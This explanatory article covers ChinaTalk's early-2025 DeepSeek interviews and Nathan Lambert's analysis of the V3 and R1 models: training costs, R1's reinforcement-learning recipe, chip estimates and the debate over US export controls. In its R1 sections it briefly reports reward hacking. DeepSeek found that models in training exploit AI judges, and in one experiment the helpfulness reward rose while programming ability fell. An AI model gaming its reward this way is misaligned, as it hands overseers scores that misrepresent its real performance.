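# ChinaTalk's DeepSeek episodes of early 2025 and Nathan Lambert's account of the models

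## The episodes, their guests and the two DeepSeek models

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. It released the language models DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American systems, apparently at a fraction of the cost. Investors sold technology shares around the world, and people in the United States argued over whether American limits on chip sales to China had failed and how large the American lead in AI was. ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, contributed to that debate with interviews of Miles Brundage, Kevin Xu and Dario Amodei. The podcast's January listings also include an episode with Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, but he recorded it before either model came out.

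Jordan Schneider founded and hosts ChinaTalk. He studied history at Yale, worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater and went to China in 2017 for a master's degree at Peking University. He started the show during his three years there, as he recalled in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a 2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, and he now has about five researchers working with him. ChinaTalk tells prospective advertisers that White House officials, agency staff and congressional aides read it, a sales pitch that the guests of early 2025 make easier to believe. ChinaTalk also lists Anthropic, Amodei's company, as a past funder but doesn't say when it received the money.

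### The two models and the fall in technology shares

V3 is a general language model of the kind behind most chatbots. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further. OpenAI had shown the reasoning approach first with o1. Brundage said R1 came about two months after o1.

DeepSeek released both models on days when they were unlikely to make Western headlines. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: What It Means and What Happens Next*, Xu pointed out that V3 came out the day after Christmas and R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and that people in the West needed about a week to grasp what R1 meant. He therefore dismissed the theories, then circulating, that DeepSeek had timed the release to hurt Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Even in China, people in the AI community rarely mentioned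 DeepSeek before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

The public noticed DeepSeek through its free chat app. Fortune (2025) reported that by late January the app had passed ChatGPT as the top-rated free app on Apple's US store. The app ran on V3, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. On 28 January, Reuters credited the app with setting off a global sell-off in technology stocks, in a story carried by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

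The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, linked shareholders' fear of a free app to the sums that American companies had just promised to spend. A week earlier OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced Stargate, a joint venture to build at least $100 billion of computing infrastructure and perhaps $500 billion over four years, money that someone would eventually have to earn back. An efficient model that anyone could download suggested that the American giants were less secure than their share prices implied, that Nvidia might sell fewer chips than investors expected, and that the industry was building too much. The same discussion also raised the opposite possibility, that people would use more AI if it were cheaper, which would sustain demand for chips.

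### Terms

Engineers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Post-training covers everything afterwards that shapes how the model behaves. Reinforcement learning, a post-training method especially important for R1, has the model attempt a task many times and adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result, either against a known answer or by running the code.

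Companies measure the computing used in training in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip running for one hour. The number needed for a given result falls over time. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, gave the round figures of 500 GPU-hours for a task at one time and 100 later.

Running a finished model takes computing power too, called inference compute. Reasoning models use a great deal of it because each step they write out requires more computation. Heim gave the example of a model that used to reply in one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use the chips. A country could therefore have enough chips to train a good reasoning model but too few to offer it to everyone who wants it.

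DeepSeek published V3 and R1 with open weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, usually without seeing the training data. Many people, including several of the guests, call such models "open source". Amodei objected to the phrase on ChinaTalk because a model has no source code to read in the usual sense, "just a bunch of numbers".

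Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train much smaller models, and Schneider said some of them could run on a handful of Mac minis. Distillation also came up as an accusation, because OpenAI believed DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission.

The US export controls limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Three Nvidia chips come up often in the interviews, and Amodei explained the differences to Schneider. The H100 was the standard chip in the United States. The first controls, in 2022, set a limit that combined a chip's computing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower links between chips. The US government extended the controls to the H800 in 2023. The H20, still legal to sell to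 China when Amodei spoke, is poorly suited to training but good at inference, a distinction that mattered more once reasoning models arrived.

### What ChinaTalk had already published

Schneider's team had covered DeepSeek before January 2025. On 27 November 2024 it published ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, an annotated translation of an interview with the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Liang had given the interview in July to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. He had made his name with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models and that funded DeepSeek.

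The interview took place because of an earlier model, V2, which DeepSeek had released in May 2024. DeepSeek charged about one yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to run it, roughly a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and a seventieth of that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their prices in response. Liang said the price war had surprised him, and that DeepSeek had simply worked out its costs and added a small margin.

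He was frank that Chinese companies were behind. He estimated that the best of them needed four times the computing power of the leading foreign laboratories, twice as much because their model design and training were weaker and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. Asked about raising capital, he replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Brundage quoted this remark on the podcast six months later.

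In its introduction to the translation, ChinaTalk credits DeepSeek's "latest R1 model" with beating o1 on several reasoning tests. In November 2024 that could only mean R1-Lite-Preview, an early version that readers today could mistake for the R1 model DeepSeek released in January 2025.

A second translation, on how DeepSeek went from hedge fund to model maker, followed on 9 December, and a short analysis of what made the company unusual came out on 12 January. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* archive page lists nine posts between 25 January and 6 February. Three are the interviews with Brundage, Xu and Amodei. Another, on 28 January, translated notes from a closed meeting two days earlier at which dozens of Chinese researchers and investors discussed the same events. The participants expected demand for computing power to stay strong.

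### The episodes in order

The running times below are from ChinaTalk's episode list. Several dates are from Lawfare, an American site on law and national security that reposts the podcast.

| Guest | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Lambert | Before 23 December 2024; on Lawfare 3 January 2025 | 47 min |
| Chris Miller and Lennart Heim | 23 December 2024; transcript early January 2025 | 88 min |
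| Miles Brundage | 24 January 2025; transcript 25 January | 32 min |
| Kevin Xu | Transcript 1 February 2025 | 71 min |
| Dario Amodei | 5 February 2025 | 43 min |
| Dylan Patel, Doug O'Laughlin and Jon of Asianometry | Between 5 and 13 February 2025 | 35 min |

Brundage had recently left OpenAI after six years there, where he ran the teams for policy research and for preparedness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Schneider recorded the interview on 24 January, before the worst of the market fall, and rushed out the transcript the next day as *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), under the line "terrible takes can't stand uncorrected". The take that had annoyed Brundage was an opinion piece arguing that DeepSeek's small computing budget proved the export controls irrelevant.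 R1 itself had not surprised him much, because he knew o1 from working at OpenAI and had spent months telling people that there was no exotic technique behind it.

Xu had worked in the Obama White House and at the code-sharing site GitHub. By 2025 he was writing the newsletter Interconnected (not to be confused with Lambert's Interconnects) and running an investment fund, Interconnected Capital. He had been on the show as early as May 2021, discussing topics including open source and American industrial policy. He wrote about V3 soon after New Year, based on its technical paper. Much of his interview was about how DeepSeek worked as a company and why it gave its models away, and he warned that it was too unusual to represent Chinese AI in general.

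Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and does not release their weights. Days before the interview, he had published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay in which he argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. Schneider discussed that argument and the objections to it with him. Anthropic competed directly with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial interest in the outcome. He was also long familiar with DeepSeek, which he said Anthropic had regarded for over a year as probably the most capable Chinese developer.

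The other two episodes matter less here. Patel and O'Laughlin work at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and Jon makes the Asianometry videos on technology and business. ChinaTalk's summary of their conversation mentions a ranking of AI companies, Tim Cook's successor at Apple and Google's plan to invest $75 billion in AI. Patel influenced the DeepSeek debate mainly through his estimates of how many chips the company had, which Amodei used. Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, and Heim discussed DeepSeek and the export controls at length. But the audio of their episode, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in o3's Age with Chris Miller + Lennart Heim* (2024), came out three days before V3, so they were talking about DeepSeek's earlier models, even though the transcript came out in January.

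### Lambert's episode

Lambert's episode, ChinaTalk's *Top AI Stories of 2024/2025 + How to Train a Model*, came out before V3, which was released on 26 December 2024. The podcast's feed runs from newest to oldest and lists the episode two places below the conversation with Miller and Heim, so it dates from 23 December at the latest. The January date comes from Lawfare, where Schneider (2025) reposted the audio on the 3rd. Even that was more than two weeks before R1 came out.

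According to the published description, the episode covers the biggest AI stories of 2024, the year to come, and what Lambert had learned from training models at the Allen Institute. The episode's page has no transcript. He may well have talked about DeepSeek, since V2 and the R1 preview were both out by then, but he could not have been judging V3 or the finished R1. He also did not return to the podcast while the argument was at its height. His name is in no other title in the podcast's feed up to mid-February 2025, and in none of the January and February posts in ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* (2025).

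Lambert's views on the two models come from his essays and interviews, not from the ChinaTalk episode. He worked at the Allen Institute on post-training, the stage at which DeepSeek turned V3 into R1. The institute releases its models openly, so he could compare DeepSeek's published methods with his own experience. In his review of 2024 for Interconnects, he named the pressure that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models were putting on American open models as one of the year's unexpected stories. In January he published essays on V3 and R1, and in the same weeks he and Patel discussed DeepSeek at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*.

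Lambert returned to ChinaTalk in May 2025 for *The AI Attention War*, and this time there is a transcript. He granted that R1 had had a "shock-and-awe factor", but he thought OpenAI's newer o3, which could search the web as it worked, would do more to change how ordinary people saw AI. In a later appearance, Schneider's *Overfit*, he explained why he needed $100 million to take on DeepSeek. In 2026 he toured China's leading AI laboratories and described what he found in AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*.

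## What the models cost and how R1 learned to reason

The number people quoted most in January 2025 was the cost of training V3, usually rounded to $5.5 million or $6 million. It comes from a table near the start of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek added up the hours its H800 chips ran and multiplied the total by $2, the hourly rent it assumed for one chip.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
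|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek warned just below the total that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Many people who repeated the figure left out the warning.

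### Are the hours plausible?

Some readers suspected DeepSeek of understating the hours. Anyone can test them with a short calculation, though it depends on how V3 works.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a "dense" model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, every parameter helps process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, and uses only about 37 billion of its parameters, between 5 and 6 per cent, for any one token. In 58 of the 61 layers that make up the model, DeepSeek divided the largest component into 257 small networks called experts. One of them processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 matches the token, uses the top eight, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches.

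On the Lex Fridman Podcast of 3 February, Patel said earlier open models of this type had usually picked two experts out of eight. Picking eight out of 256 saves much more computation but is harder to manage. Without correction, a model may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which, Lambert explained, conflicts with the main goal of predicting text. DeepSeek relied mostly on another method. It gave each expert a small handicap or bonus that affected only which experts were selected, and adjusted it after every training step according to how many tokens the expert had received. Lambert could not say how much this change had helped, but he thought DeepSeek's efficiency came from many small gains of this kind.

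Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Dividing by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. The research group Epoch AI did the same calculation in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. It put the H800's top speed at 1,500 trillion operations per second with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work, which means the chips ran at about 23 per cent of their maximum. If DeepSeek had hidden most of the hours, the calculated speed would have been implausibly high. Epoch AI thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for such a model.

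The likely reason is traffic between chips. A token's eight experts usually sit on different chips, so data has to move between chips at every layer. Epoch AI estimated that sending tokens to their experts once per layer would take 11 days of the 55-day run if everything went over the slower network between machines, and training needs several such transfers. DeepSeek ran the transfers while the chips were computing and restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. According to Patel, its engineers also wrote their own low-level code for the transfers instead of using Nvidia's standard library, because the H800's links were slow.

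The calculation relies on DeepSeek's reported token count. Amodei noted in a footnote to his essay that outsiders can verify V3's size from the published weights but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Still, a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B makes the result seem plausible. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours, nearly twelve times as many as DeepSeek's pretraining run, for a model with eleven times as many active parameters.

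### What the $5.6 million leaves out

Lambert accepted DeepSeek's count of GPU hours, but in his January essay for Interconnects, *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, he called it "deceptive" to treat the cost of renting GPUs for the final training run as the cost of the model. He later added a note saying that DeepSeek had itself stated the figure's limits and that his complaint was mainly about the public reaction.

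Lambert knew from his own work how much such a figure leaves out. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's post-training project, his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe, and a table like DeepSeek's would count only the last of them. Laboratories also test pretraining ideas on thousands of small models before training a large one. Lambert guessed that such experiments for V3 had used two to four times as much computing as the reported run. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, that would add between $11 million and $22 million.

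DeepSeek reported that V3's training run never had to restart from an earlier point. Avoiding restarts takes experience, which also costs money. Lambert told Fridman that some of the institute's earlier models had become unstable on text from a Reddit forum called microwavegang, where people post long rows of the letter M to imitate a microwave oven.

The largest sums in his essay are for the company as a whole. He estimated that electricity for a cluster of more than 10,000 high-end chips cost over $10 million a year. The chips themselves probably cost more than $1 billion, based on a price of $30,000 for each H100. The V3 paper had 139 technical authors, whose pay could easily exceed another $10 million a year. He estimated that a year of running DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million, and said the same operation in the United States could easily cost over $1 billion. These were rough guesses,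 and he did not know what it cost to do business in China or whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips.

SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres. In *DeepSeek Debates*, it called the pretraining cost "a very narrow portion of the total" and was confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. This doesn't corroborate Lambert's $500 million, which covered all of DeepSeek's costs for a single year. Both figures also depend on outside estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had.

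The final run and the experiments together come to less than $30 million, even on Lambert's higher guess for the experiments. Most of his $500 million would therefore have paid for other projects, staff and equipment that DeepSeek could use again. The $500 million is a fair estimate of what a company must spend to be able to make V3, but calling it the price of the model would be as misleading as using the $5.6 million figure.

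A newcomer also could not have reproduced V3 by renting the same number of chips for the same number of hours. DeepSeek had not released its training data or code, and Lambert said on the podcast that the cost of replication would be "far, far higher" without the data, and that the same was true of the code. But he expected $5.5 million to be enough for a model of V3's quality within a few years.

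### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei also accepted the $5.6 million figure, but he disputed the claim that American companies had spent billions on the same thing. He told Schneider on ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling roughly fourfold a year, and that V3 fit that trend. To him, the new development was that a Chinese company had got there first.

Amodei wrote in his essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of 2024, had cost "a few $10M's" to train and had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. If training costs fall fourfold per year, an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by an amount he equated with a factor of two in training cost, so an on-trend V3 could have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. If "a few" means three or four, Sonnet actually cost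 five to seven times as much as V3, which is why he called DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

The result depends on that factor of two. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, a saving of five to seven times was ahead of Amodei's trend. He gave no measurement to support the factor, and he was judging a rival to his own product. The results of DeepSeek's own tests were mixed. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the reasoning model, reports that V3 scored 90.2 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 78.3 for Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software faults, V3 scored 42.0 per cent and Sonnet 50.8. The mathematics score may overstate the quality of V3's pretraining, because DeepSeek had used outputs from an early R1 model in V3's post-training.

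Later evidence favours Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. If that rate already applied in 2024, the cost would fall by a factor of about four to six in nine to twelve months, and V3 would be close to the trend even if it equalled Sonnet. Epoch AI, which had no model of its own to defend, also concluded in early 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency.

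Amodei argued that as training costs fall, companies put the savings into training better models instead of spending less, because a better model is worth so much more to them. Lambert thought DeepSeek's cost figure was too small to represent what the company had spent, while Amodei thought people were comparing it with the wrong American figure.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek began its work on R1 with a trial model called R1-Zero, built from V3's base model, which had only been pretrained. Companies normally begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on many worked examples of good answers. DeepSeek skipped this step because it hypothesized that human examples might keep the model from finding better ways to reason.

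DeepSeek's only instruction to the model was to write its reasoning between two markers and then its answer. DeepSeek scored each attempt by fixed rules. A mathematics answer scored 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 if it didn't, and a program had to pass a set of tests. Answers in the required format received a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to judge reasoning because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

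At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to the same question with one another. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are):

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

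Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is correct. All four are in the right format, so the format reward is the same for each and can be left out. The remaining rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training then makes the first answer much more likely and the others somewhat less likely. If three of the four answers were correct, each correct one would get only about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

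DeepSeek also limited how far each update could go. For every answer, the algorithm tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

A is the advantage, and ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clip limits ρ to a set range, so raising ρ above the upper limit for a good answer doesn't increase the objective any further. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

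The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final score of a half-written answer. This takes a lot of computation, and it works badly for long reasoning because the first model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 such steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because DeepSeek took its mathematics training questions only from competitions before 2023.

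The answers also grew longer, though DeepSeek didn't reward length, and the model revisited its work more often. The word "wait" was rare early in training and became frequent after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presented this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and scores and answer lengths both jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain some of the change. Lambert listed the "aha moment" among the things in the paper that annoyed him.

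### The full recipe for R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, starting again from V3's base model.

1. DeepSeek collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, had people and V3 rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
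3. It gathered about 600,000 correct reasoning answers, mostly from the stage-two model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable questions with general requests, for which other AI models judged helpfulness and safety.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. In the table, the instruction score comes from IF-Eval, and the chat score comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses another AI model to compare answers. The programming rating is on the scale used by Codeforces, a programming competition site.

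| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Instructions (%) | Chat (%) | Programming rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 1444 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 1534 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 1687 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 1746 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 2029 |

R1 matched OpenAI's o1, which scored 79.2 per cent on AIME. In mathematics, though, it was barely better than R1-Zero, and on a Chinese olympiad it did worse, scoring 78.8 per cent to R1-Zero's 88.1. The four stages mainly improved R1's conversation, instruction-following and programming. They also gave it a chatty, first-person style of reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this style came largely from their own choices and might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

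In the fourth stage, DeepSeek used the AI judges only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In an experiment with the helpfulness judge, the model's reward had kept rising while its programming got worse.

### How Lambert and Brundage read the recipe

Lambert published *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* on Interconnects the day after R1 came out. He thought most of the learning came from the reward for correct answers, while the rewards for format and language kept the model stable and pleasant to use. He considered the choice of algorithm less important than the questions and how DeepSeek scored them. He was also struck that R1-Zero had trained for thousands of steps, whereas his own team normally ran hundreds, and only about 50 for its largest models.

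Lambert complained that DeepSeek had said almost nothing about its training questions. The later version of the paper gives some of the missing detail, listing about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Lambert still considered R1 a turning point, because researchers had previously had no clear founding paper on reasoning models. He predicted "huge amounts of progress in 2025", with more of it in the open. He expected most laboratories to skip the R1-Zero stage and take their first examples from R1.

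Brundage drew a similar lesson. The people he had argued with about o1 suspected that it used something like Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branches of a possible solution and scores them. He told Schneider that DeepSeek had matched o1 with "more or less pure RL" (reinforcement learning). That strengthened the case that OpenAI had done the same, he said, though there was no conclusive evidence. He compared the moment to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, when a fairly simple idea had begun to work and mainly needed more computing power.

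Plain reinforcement learning was enough, but only with a strong base model. Brundage mentioned a new replication from Berkeley in which the choice of algorithm hardly mattered and a better base model helped. Lambert suspected that the R1-Zero method would fail on older base models whose pretraining data contained no examples of questions and answers. DeepSeek had trained V3's base model on a great deal of mathematics and code. The training data also included web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek said it had not added on purpose. The method also needed answers that could be checked, and DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was too hard to determine whether they were correct.

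### What R1 added to the cost

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025. Amodei supposed that R1 had been "very cheap" to make once V3 existed, and Epoch AI estimated about $1 million. Later that year, DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 in *Nature*, based on 147,000 GPU-hours at the same assumed $2 per hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the later training of R1 took 41,000, and preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000.

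Epoch AI had assumed that the model wrote about 65,000 answers per training step, a number from DeepSeek's earlier work, which it called its biggest uncertainty. The real number was 512. Epoch's estimate was still only three to four times too high, so each answer must have used far more chip time than Epoch had assumed.

The $294,000 figure has the same limits as the V3 figure. It excludes DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a smaller model and the cost of V3 itself. Including the hours for V3's base model brings the total to about $5.9 million, and the reasoning training is 5 per cent of that.

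DeepSeek charged users $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin, since DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to what it cost to run. Lambert expected a price war.

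## Whether DeepSeek weakened the case for chip export controls

The US government had limited chip sales to slow Chinese AI, and a Chinese company had nearly caught up anyway. On 29 January 2025, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* that the controls might even be speeding China up. American engineers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, he wrote, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find ways to train models with less. Once China could make its own leading chips, which he considered inevitable, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

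Villasenor also mentioned two older weaknesses of the export controls. A black market supplied banned chips, and Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China through domestic investment and light regulation instead of trying to slow China down.

The argument continued after the excitement about R1 faded. In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* again cited DeepSeek as a company that had adapted to hardware limits, through better memory management and synthetic data (training material that models generate). But it accepted that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power.

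Schneider put to Amodei Nvidia's argument against export controls, which is that the fewer chips Nvidia sells in China, the more customers Huawei gets for its Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative. He also suggested to Xu that if developers around the world settled on DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek made them run well on Ascend chips, cloud companies outside China might start buying from Huawei too.

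Xu was more concerned about software. Most developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and he thought few would switch to Huawei's Ascend chips even if the hardware were better. But DeepSeek's engineers had learned to program Nvidia's chips at a level below CUDA, and he told ChinaTalk that this skill could help Huawei improve its software.

### Brundage and Xu on what the controls had achieved

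Brundage told Schneider that "nobody wants fewer chips" and asked why, if having fewer were an advantage, one wouldn't take chips away from American companies. He granted that scarcity had pushed DeepSeek to find efficient methods, perhaps sooner than its American rivals, and that the controls had made this more likely. But DeepSeek would still have liked another 100,000 or 200,000 Nvidia chips.

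This doesn't fully answer Villasenor, because a company can want more chips and still learn more from working with few. But scarcity helps China overtake the United States only if the lessons stay in China, and DeepSeek published its methods. SemiAnalysis expected Western labs to copy them almost immediately. When everyone has the same methods, companies with more chips benefit more from those methods.

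Brundage's main complaint was that people confused an imperfect policy with a counterproductive one. He thought the controls had slowed China's ability to use AI on a large scale, even though they had not stopped Chinese AI and might have led China to invest more in making chips.

Brundage illustrated the point by supposing that China had the best possible reasoning model, already distilled to the smallest size that preserved its abilities. China would still want to use the model for medicine, cyber security and homework at the same time, and to run it hundreds of times on hard problems before picking the best answer. Every extra copy would need chips. He compared this to wanting more than one Einstein, and more than a minute of his time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which ChinaTalk first published that April, similarly predicted that Chinese models would probably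 match American ones within the year while the United States kept far more total computing power.

Brundage would have preferred finer controls that allowed civilian uses in China, but these would need more staff at the Commerce Department and perhaps tracking devices on chips. He feared that Nvidia would use DeepSeek's story to get the existing rules relaxed.

Xu thought the controls had "worked reasonably well" and that Chinese laboratories would have gone much further without them. Liang said at a January meeting with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, that DeepSeek needed more chips, according to what Xu called the most reliable leak from the meeting. But Xu saw the controls as only a tactic in the Biden administration's strategy of "small yard, high fence", or strict limits on a narrow range of technologies. He thought the important question was whether Donald Trump would keep that strategy.

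Early signs of Trump's policy on the controls conflicted. Trump called cheaper AI "a positive", while Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of theft and promised to enforce the controls rigorously. Schneider had worried that Trump would trade the controls away for Chinese purchases of soybeans, and he took Lutnick's testimony as a first sign that this wouldn't happen.

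### Amodei on scale and the value of a lead

Amodei's defence of the controls depended on how many chips China could get. In his essay, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have enough chips. If China did too, Amodei thought it might put more of its talent and industry into military uses and take the lead. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would be ahead for a while, and could perhaps use AI to develop better AI and stay ahead.

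He argued that DeepSeek's success didn't count against the controls, because they weren't meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. In his view, smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

Amodei also wanted to ban the H20. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference, so DeepSeek might have used H20s for part of R1's training. He conceded to Schneider that Huawei would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but considered that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, and by 2030 at the latest.

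He hoped to use the time for safety. If the United States and China were level, neither could slow down without falling behind, and opponents of American AI safety laws would be right that China would jump ahead. With a two-year lead, the largest he thought feasible, American developers could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. He told ChinaTalk that the plan might prove futile.

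Amodei and Brundage disagreed about why DeepSeek had become so efficient. Brundage thought it had done so out of necessity. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. Who was right depends largely on how many chips DeepSeek had.

### DeepSeek's chips

Amodei told Schneider that his figure of about 50,000 chips came from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. The estimate covered Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei had said "50,000 H100s" in some interviews and corrected himself in a footnote to the essay.

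SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and its estimates implied some 30,000 H20s as well. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which had also bought 10,000 A100s, an older model, before the controls began. Amodei inferred that the H800s had probably arrived before the 2023 ban and that any H100s were smuggled or obtained through shell companies abroad. He saw the mixture as a sign that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules.

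The Chinese researchers and investors at the closed meeting of 26 January rejected the figure. In the notes ChinaTalk translated, they estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s before the ban, and said it bought no banned chips. They were relying on public information, so their figures were also an outside estimate.

V3's pretraining run needed only about 2,000 chips, so it is consistent with either estimate of how many DeepSeek had. But the lower estimate would undermine Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its American rivals. He guessed that the largest of those rivals had two to three times as many chips as the 50,000 he attributed to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had 13,000, most of them old, those rivals had at least about eight times as many, and scarcity becomes a much better explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency.

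### Distillation and theft

Limits on chips would matter less if Chinese companies could copy American models. SemiAnalysis thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. Amodei took no position on that accusation, but he said such claims could be tested by generating many answers from both models and comparing them, because a distilled model tends to share the mannerisms of the original. He hoped someone would turn this into a proper statistical test.

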